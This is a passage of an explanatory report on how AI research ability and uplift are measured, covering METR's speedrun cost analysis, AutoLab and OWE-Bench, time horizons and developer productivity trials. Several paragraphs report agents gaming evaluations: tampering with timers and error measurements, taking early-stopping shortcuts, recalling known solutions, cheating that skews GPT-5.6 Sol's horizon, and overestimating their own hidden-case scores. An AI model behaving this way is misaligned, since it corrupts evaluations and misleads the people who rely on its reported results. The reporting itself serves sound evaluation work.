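| Cost of a 1% improvement by people | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human labor costs four times what METR assumed, the agents are worth using for budgets of around $10,000. If it costs 2.5 times less than assumed, the agents are hardly worth starting, and GPT-5.5 comes out slightly ahead of Opus 4.8. The finding that the agents achieved only 1% to 1.5% is much more robust, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of how long the human work took.

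Making the agents cheaper to run wouldn't change this result much, because they found most of their improvements early and then levelled off. GPU time for experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted much of that time, so the agents would have reached about the same limit for less money. METR explains the levelling off with a model in which agents can only find certain kinds of improvement, so a second run mostly finds the same things as the first and doubling the budget doesn't double the gain.

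The test was difficult to run fairly because models could recall known improvements instead of finding their own. When METR started agents from a record set in November 2024, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". METR discarded those runs and used the March 2026 record instead, since none of the models it tested seemed able to recall later records. But AI systems had contributed to that record, and may have already made some of the improvements that are easiest for an agent to find.

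The other problem was cheating. In early versions, agents tried to tamper with the timer and the measurement of the model's error, so METR moved both out of their reach. Some agents then found a brittle shortcut by stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target. The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best models' ideas and would have accepted about 70% of them. METR estimated that these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer called one of GPT-5.5's changes, a faster way of loading data, the "coolest one", but described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs".

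Simple ideas can still be valuable. In April, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by originality. By then, people had made training 31 times faster, and shallow or moderate ideas alone accounted for a factor of about 21. One record gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released software library. Four of the records were credited to an AI agent and a person together, and METR classified all four as shallow or moderate. Many recent human records were too, so METR didn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people. One of the agents also discovered that the code had been ignoring a setting, which no one had noticed for months.

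The July results are already somewhat dated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out that METR had not tested the then-new Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The method also measures agents working alone, whereas most researchers use them as assistants, and a person who knew which of the agent's ideas to pursue might do better with the agent than either would alone. Models that can make unoptimised code dozens of times faster, as in Anthropic's task, gained only a percent or so on code that experts had already spent two years improving.

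### Long runs and open questions

Research also involves deciding what to try and learning from failure. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., August 2026) examined how agents handle these steps over several hours. It used 36 tasks from *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Each task starts with a working but deliberately poor program, and scores run from 0 for that program to 1 for an expert's version. Each of seven models attempted every task three times, for a total of 756 runs.

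Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with an average score of 0.74, or 0.79 counting only the best of its three attempts at each task. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.24 on average scores but only 0.12 on best attempts. So the weaker models could often find a good solution, but less reliably. The extra reliability was expensive. Opus 4.7 cost about $90 per task, while GPT-5.5 came within 0.02 of Opus 4.7's best-attempt score for about $17.

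Li and colleagues also used the logs to score three parts of the process separately: how quickly an agent found a promising direction, whether its code worked, and whether it kept its gains and recovered from setbacks. In the seven tasks on developing models, the agents scored 0.99 for working code but only 0.74 for keeping gains and recovering. They often followed a good result with a worse one and failed to recover. In GPU programming, by contrast, the agents struggled to find improvements but rarely lost the ones they found.

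Notes from earlier work didn't always help. When Li and colleagues gave models the experience gathered on other tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.09, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.02. An agent's notes may contain useful discoveries as well as wrong conclusions that it later relies on.

Li and colleagues took each model's best solution to each task and used language models to judge whether the method was new. Only three of the 252 solutions qualified. They concluded that current agents are closer to engineering optimisers than to autonomous researchers. The tasks probably explain part of this result, since most human engineers given twelve hours to speed up a program would also use techniques they already knew. Only seven of the 36 tasks involved developing models, and ten were puzzles.

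A fairer test of originality needs a question that nobody has answered in public. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that had been written but not yet published, and the paper's authors graded the agent's work. The agent can't have memorised the answer, and the graders understand the problem better than almost anyone else. The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to ordinary peer review, but overworked reviewers often disagree with each other about human papers too.

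In July, Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents using two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both results.

Of these tests, this one comes closest to the work that the policy thresholds describe, but it is also the smallest, with only two papers. The graders knew they were judging an AI system's attempt at their own question, and they may have preferred answers that resembled theirs. Six days is also short compared with the months that a research paper often takes. But the results fit Li and colleagues' finding, from a much larger sample and a completely different method, that the agents' engineering is reliable but their research judgement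 is weak.

### What automatic scoring leaves out

Choosing between research ideas produces no number that a program can score. Other results can be measured but are too expensive to check repeatedly. METR's example is a new method for training large models, which may need millions of dollars of computing to show whether it works at full size. Benchmarks therefore favour problems with quick, cheap feedback, where agents also benefit most from their speed.

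Another difficulty is that an agent that can check its score as often as it likes may learn to raise its score without solving the problem. Cole and colleagues designed OWE-Bench to measure this. It has 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Six involve machine learning, such as teaching a small language model chess tactics. Agents can test their work on some cases while they develop it, but the final score comes from hidden cases.

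All 14 models in the November 2026 results did worse on the hidden cases, by 18 points out of 100 on average. When Cole and colleagues had the models predict their scores on the hidden cases, the predictions were 21 points too high on average. This matters for AI research because a training method that works in small experiments is useful only if it also works in the next, larger model. A researcher who routinely overestimated new results by that much would waste a lot of compute on failed follow-ups.

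The time limit also affects which model scores highest. Every model that Cole and colleagues tested at different limits improved with more time, but GPT-6 Astra led when time was short, while Claude Fable 5.2 led at the full limit with 54.6%. A benchmark that reports scores at a single limit can therefore rank two models in the wrong order for longer runs.

### Saturation

As a pass-or-fail test, RE-Bench is close to saturation, the point at which its scores no longer separate the best models. Opus 4.6 passed 97% of the time, which leaves later models almost no room to score higher. In November 2025, Anthropic was already describing its own tests of AI research ability as nearly saturated.

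A benchmark can saturate suddenly, even without a new model. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Its developers had just published results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that the same model did far better with different software around it. The developers also found and fixed some grading errors. Within days, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* announced that the benchmark was finished. Anyone who had relied on the earlier score would have badly underestimated the model.

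Benchmark designers can respond by choosing harder tasks. Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a leading model, averaged over three attempts, got two-thirds of the way to the estimated ceiling. About 400 tasks passed their automated checks, and they kept 26. This leaves models plenty of room to improve, but the best model's 54.6% is low partly because the designers removed the tasks that models were good at. The score measures performance on unusually difficult problems, so it would be a poor estimate of how often an agent succeeds at ordinary engineering.

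Another response to saturation is to measure cost as well as success. When several models can reach the same score, testers can compare how much each costs to run to get there, as METR (2026) suggests in a note on metrics. This keeps the benchmark useful for tracking efficiency, although a model that does old tasks more cheaply can't necessarily do new ones.

Contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun have no maximum score, so they can't saturate in the usual way. But METR's expenditure horizon exists only while agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. If agents kept finding improvements as steadily as human experts, at the same cost or less, people would not become the better choice at any budget, and there would be no horizon to report. METR notes that if this happened across all of AI research, the work would count as automated under many companies' definitions.

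## How is a time horizon measured?

Nobody can directly compare scores on a saturated benchmark with scores on the harder one that replaces it, so the record of AI progress breaks into short pieces. In March 2025, METR proposed a scale that could join them. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, ranked tasks from several benchmarks by how long each takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task on that scale at which it should succeed half the time. The chart of these horizons soon had a following well beyond AI research, including Wall Street investors, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

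The name is slightly misleading, because a five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about five hours, not to how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

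### From human times to a curve

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are single steps of programming work that take a person a few seconds. One long task in the original study was to write code that processes payments and avoids duplicates when transactions arrive from different time zones in different currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and in METR's data the task takes an expert 23 hours 37 minutes, according to Gary Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph*. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that no single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025.

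METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the task's length is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.

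Next, METR gives the model tools, adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main suite. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and rescore them where necessary. The whole process takes at least a week or two.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success, P, from the length of the task:

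P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting finds the values of h and b that best match the results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. The odds of success, P / (1 − P), simplify to (h / t)^b. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, lengthening a task from 10 minutes to 20 lowers the odds by the same factor as lengthening it from 10 hours to 20.

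### One curve worked through

On METR's older suite of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two numbers determine the whole curve. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so (289 / 27)^b = 4, which gives a slope of b = ln 4 / ln 10.7 = 0.585. Each doubling of a task's length therefore divides the odds of success by 2^0.585, or 1.5. A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1, which corresponds to a task length of 289 / 19^(1/0.585), or just under two minutes. The slope, the 95% figure and the other values in this table are calculated from METR's two horizons.

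| Length of task for a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 2 minutes | 95% | Arithmetic |
| 27 minutes | 80% | METR |
| 1 hour | 71% | Arithmetic |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | METR |
| 8 hours | 43% | Arithmetic |
| 40 hours | 22% | Arithmetic |

This curve implies that a model with a horizon of nearly five hours would fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks and complete more than a fifth of week-long ones. The 95% figure depends on the logistic shape holding far from the middle of the curve, and a few broken tasks could change it a lot. For similar reasons, METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time.

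Marcus's main complaint about the chart, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), is that 50% success is a low bar and that the chart doesn't address reliable performance at all. This objection matters for the length of a model's horizon, since Opus 4.5's 95% horizon was about 150 times shorter than its 50% horizon. It matters much less for the trend, because METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown in very similar ways.

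A 50% success rate can also be an average over tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the older suite. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew in advance which tasks it always completed could rely on it for some two-hour jobs.

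### How fast horizons have grown

Horizons have gone from minutes to days in under four years.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
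| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reported June 2026 | 11, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating | METR did not consider the figures robust |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | On a newer suite with longer tasks |

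The values up to Opus 4.5 come from the January table in which METR (2026) introduced the current suite. They predate a March correction that lowered the newest models' horizons. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported the figure for GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

The growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. The last column below is arithmetic.

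| Models released since | Doubling time, older suite | Doubling time, current suite | Growth per year, current suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row is nearly the same for both suites partly because METR never retested GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused their old values. In the other rows, changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. On the new suite, the time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new suite better overall, but has no strict rule for which tasks belong in it. The intervals for the doubling time since 2023 overlap, at 129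 to 211 days on the older suite and 107 to 161 days on the new one.

Growth since 2024 may also look so fast because it includes a stretch where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of the flat stretch during 2024, going from about 4 minutes to roughly 40 with OpenAI's o1 in December. A doubling time measured from 2024 may therefore overstate how fast ability was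 growing.

The latest measurement falls between the two faster rates. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an updated chart with longer tasks. Faisal puts the new doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days), which is tenfold growth a year.

METR also compared different curves and found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise towards infinity at a fixed date. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it sees no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data could put the ceiling almost anywhere. The choice of curve matters mostly to forecasters, who extend it into the future.

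### Why the newest scores are the least certain

METR needs both tasks that the model passes and tasks that it fails in order to find where a curve crosses 50%. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of those, and the other 26 times are estimates. Even fewer tasks take more than 16 hours, and METR has warned since May that measurements above that length are unreliable.

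METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs at random, refitting the curve each time, and recording how much the horizon varies. The estimates stay fairly close together for a model such as GPT-4, which failed most of the suite, but range from 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress.

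Opus 4.6's score of 12 hours was above the previous trend line, and many people took it as a sign that progress had accelerated. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, replied that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. He quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, didn't take the score literally either, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she still concluded that her January forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

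Statistical choices also matter more near the top of the scale. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. When a model passes most of the tasks, few results constrain where its curve falls, so a small change to the penalty can change its horizon a lot.

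Cheating causes much more uncertainty. In June, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting these runs as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, equivalent to roughly 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Adding tasks wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because METR would still have to decide whether cheating counts as success. A company could apply one scoring rule consistently and still get a misleading trend if newer models cheat more often than older ones.

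### The people behind the times

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He objects, among other things, that METR based its estimates of how long tasks take humans on a very small, biased sample of its own peers, and wasn't open enough about this.

METR describes its testers as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. That addresses doubts about their ability, but does little to address doubts about the sample's size or representativeness. METR concedes that its times are probably too long for an expert in an ordinary job, because its testers come to each task without any background, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code could be much faster, and Naam cites an estimate that the difference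 could be as much as tenfold.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* notes that METR times only people who succeed. Suppose the earlier example included a fourth person who gave up but would have needed 16 hours to finish. Counting those 16 hours would raise the geometric mean from 4 hours to 5.7. Leaving out failed attempts therefore makes tasks look shorter than they are and gives models that complete them too low a horizon.

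*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to test how much these problems matter. Taking failed human attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28–47%. If every human time were wrong in the same direction by the typical difference between people, horizons would be 2.3 times too high or too low. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is a pseudonymous forum post with code written almost entirely by AI, so it needs checking. Still, the result makes sense, because an error that all the models share doesn't change the growth rate.

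Witkin's objection to the sample therefore mainly concerns the level of the time horizon, and it affects the trend only if the error depends on task length. For example, suppose the best measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year, which is three doublings of four months each. If METR's times are right for the one-hour tasks but twice as long as they should be for the eight-hour ones, the true rise is from 1 hour to 4 hours, which is two doublings of six months each.

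This is a realistic worry, because METR estimated most of the long times instead of measuring them. ErnestScribbler also mentions that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't rule out. If so, those people would have finished the tasks faster than typical testers, and models would have improved faster than the chart shows.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic, and he credits METR with acknowledging this. He quotes the original paper's list of differences from real work. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgements. The model never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently or penalize a mistake severely.

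METR accepts much of this criticism. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work they did substantially worse when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI system can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. Witkin is therefore right that the chart isn't a list of jobs AI can do, though METR doesn't present it as one.

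It is harder to tell whether the trend is also different for messy work. If models' horizons on real projects were always a tenth of those on METR's tasks, they would follow the same trend about 13 months later (3.3 doublings at four months each). If the gap kept widening, horizons on real projects would grow more slowly than the chart suggests.

Some evidence supports a constant gap. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth in time horizons, though their lengths differed widely. However, the data were often less reliable than those for the software tasks, and most came from existing benchmarks, which also favour problems with clear answers.

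The argument for a widening gap comes from how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, because a program can check the answers. This training method is harder to use where success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. People still disagree about how to interpret the gap between METR's tests and OpenAI's records of real work.

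Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement in their November update. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

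AI models are improving at evaluation design, however. Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models reached a grade METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These two grades show the direction of change but can't give a doubling time, because nobody knows how far apart they are. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

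Epoch AI addressed the same question by giving models work that its staff needed done. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models this way, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

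## How much faster do people work with AI?

A model that can't do an employee's job may still help the employee do it faster. Researchers call this gain uplift, meaning how much more people get done, or how much faster they work, with AI than without it. Uplift is hard to measure because the same person can't do a task for the first time both with and without AI. A developer who has fixed a bug with AI already knows the answer, so timing them on the same bug without AI would prove little. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is also unreliable, because the keenest users may have been faster to begin with.

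### A coin toss for each task

A randomised trial solves this problem by leaving the choice to chance. Each developer lists tasks that they want to do anyway. A simulated coin toss then marks each task "AI allowed" or "AI not allowed", and the developer does the work under that rule and records the time. With enough tasks, hard and easy jobs end up spread about evenly between the two groups, so a lasting difference in time must come from AI. METR measures the effect as

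S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI not allowed) − 1

If tasks take 90 minutes on average with AI and 120 without, S is −25%, meaning AI saved a quarter of the time.

It matters that developers define the tasks before the coin toss. Earlier field experiments counted lines of code or pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. As Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, AI can raise those counts without making anyone more productive, because it may write longer code or lead people to split one change into several. Other trials timed everyone on the same small exercise. One found a 56% speed-up in writing a very basic web server, but a model's training data contains a lot of similar code.

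Developers could also choose not to use AI when they expected no benefit, and recordings showed that they didn't use it in about 16% of the tasks where METR allowed it. The trial therefore measures the effect of being allowed to use AI rather than the effect of using it.

### The slowdown of early 2025

Becker and colleagues ran their trial for METR between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

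In a trial by METR, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists forecast an average reduction of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though they were reasonably good at predicting how long each task would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times.

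The screen recordings suggest some reasons for the slowdown. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. AI slowed them down more on tasks they already knew well. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a lot.

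The estimated slowdown has a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and it depends on a statistical correction. The raw average times differed by 34%, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Adjusting for the developers' own forecasts of difficulty reduced the difference to 19%.

Today's models are so much better that the slowdown is only of historical interest. The gap of about 40 percentage points between how much people thought AI sped them up and its measured effect is still relevant, because companies continue to ask their staff how much AI helps. But that estimate comes from 16 people, only 44% of whom had used Cursor before.

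### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They did more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16 | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
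| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later estimates point to a speed-up, though both intervals include zero. METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial was losing developers and tasks that would have shown a larger effect. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

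A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back tasks on which it helps. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to half an hour and makes no difference to the other six, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks on which AI helps, the trial includes only seven tasks. Their total falls from 14 hours to 12.5, a measured saving of only 11%.

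Pay may explain some of the refusals, since METR had cut it to $50 an hour. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some did better or worse work depending on whether they could use AI, so tasks that took the same time weren't necessarily done equally well. Others started an AI agent and worked on something else while it ran, which made it unclear how much time they had spent on the first task.

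METR described its data as only very weak evidence for the size of the change since early 2025. In its *Progress Report* (2026), a short summary for the same winter, METR sounded more confident that recent models "cause material acceleration", although it also called the trial method "now unreliable". The claim of acceleration relies partly on METR's conversations with developers, because the measured times alone are consistent with no speed-up.

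A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to adjust for the missing developers and tasks. Using assumptions that deliberately favoured high speed-ups, it estimated a speed-up of about 20%. The post doesn't present this as a best guess, and no reanalysis can recover how fast the developers who stayed away would have been. Still, it suggests that correcting for a moderate amount of missing data wouldn't raise the estimate to the doubling that many developers report.

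METR is considering several other designs. It could run shorter, more intensive trials at higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to take part. It could set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from withholding tasks but make the work less realistic. Or it could assign each person to work entirely with or without AI. That would also reduce the selection of tasks, but people who depend on AI would be even less willing to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

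Field experiments have had mixed results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of these tools, reports that some experiments by other researchers found no significant change in the number of pull requests developers merged, while another found a significant increase. Most existing research covers assistants built into code editors, which do less on their own than the newer command-line agents.

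### Speed, value and progress

Uplift can mean how much faster a task goes, how much more value a person produces, or how much faster the whole organisation advances. The three can be very different.

In May, METR (2026) explained how AI's effects on speed and value differ when people change what they work on. Suppose an engineer produces four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%.

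However, the engineer can use the spare time for more work. If they still divide the day equally, they produce four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken 12 hours before. The uplift on these new tasks is 50%. The gain in value is between the uplift on the old tasks and the uplift on the new ones. In METR's example, value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, which rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

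The differences are larger if a pull request took five hours before AI and takes one hour now:

| What the uplift measures | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Value produced | 41% | 124% |
| Time saved on the new tasks | 50% | 200% |

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the mathematics behind this ordering. The ordering holds if people know how much AI helps with each task and arrange their time to produce as much value as possible. The 2025 trial is a reason to doubt that people know this, and METR accepts that the order could sometimes reverse in practice.

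METR calls a job that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". For example, an academic might spend a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI doesn't speed up the rest of the academic's work, the whole week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without it. The academic could truthfully report a 3.9-fold speed-up even if the website had little value.

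Estimates based on records of AI use can also be too high. In February, METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate how much time Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had saved on the tasks where they used it. The estimates ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The researcher who did the analysis treated them as a soft upper bound, because people who save that much time on some tasks probably don't create 10 times as much value.

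A company may speed up by less than its researchers do, for instance because chips are scarce. It could instead speed up by more, because measuring each researcher's output can miss the work AI agents do on their own and the gains from reorganising teams.

Thomas Kwa of METR used the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic to estimate how much coding agents had increased researchers' effective output (Kwa, 2026). He concluded that they had more than doubled it under every economic model he considered, but he assumed that each line of code was as useful and concise as before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. His estimate also concerns researchers' output, not the company's rate of progress.

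### Asking people about their own work

Surveys can cover people who would never agree to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It asked them one question about speed and three about value. One of the value questions was how long they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of them, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

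Respondents' median estimate of their uplift from AI was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. Their median estimate of value uplift was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5x.

METR had expected higher answers for speed than for value, but the answers about value were also inconsistent with each other. Needing twice as long to do the same work should be roughly equivalent to producing half the value in the same time, yet METR got noticeably different answers when it asked the question in these two ways.

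Survey respondents remembered a 1.3x gain from AI in March 2025. In a trial that METR was running that month, developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast, when they had actually worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed. The survey covered different people doing different work, so its respondents may really have been faster. But the trial suggests that even people whom AI had slowed down would report a gain of about 1.3x.

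METR looked closely at seven respondents who gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they were more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, but they may also have overcorrected or had work that suited AI less.

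Another weakness is the sample, which METR recruited from GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR also asked what respondents would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median was 29% of their salary, which fits the idea that they find AI very useful. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because an AI model estimated the salaries and partly because employers receive much of the benefit.

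The wider research has similar problems. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of studies of AI coding assistants, found more positive effects than neutral or negative ones, but concluded that how strong the positive effects appear depends partly on how researchers measure productivity. For example, if a questionnaire asks only whether people agree that AI made them faster, researchers can't distinguish people whom AI slowed down from people for whom it made no difference, since both groups would disagree.

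Nobody has a reliable way to correct for this bias. METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that compared self-reports with measurements for the same people on the same measure. Subtracting 40 percentage points from every later survey's estimate would assume that people still misjudge by the same amount, even though the tools and their experience have changed.

Surveys may still be useful for comparisons. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies use them to check whether AI is helping safety research as much as capabilities research. If safety and capabilities researchers overstate their uplift by the same factor, the ratio between the two is still correct. METR also wants to survey its respondents again, which would show whether the 2.5x they forecast for 2027 matches what they report that year.

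### A staff survey as threshold evidence

Anthropic used a much smaller survey to help decide whether a model could automate research. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to do all the work involved.

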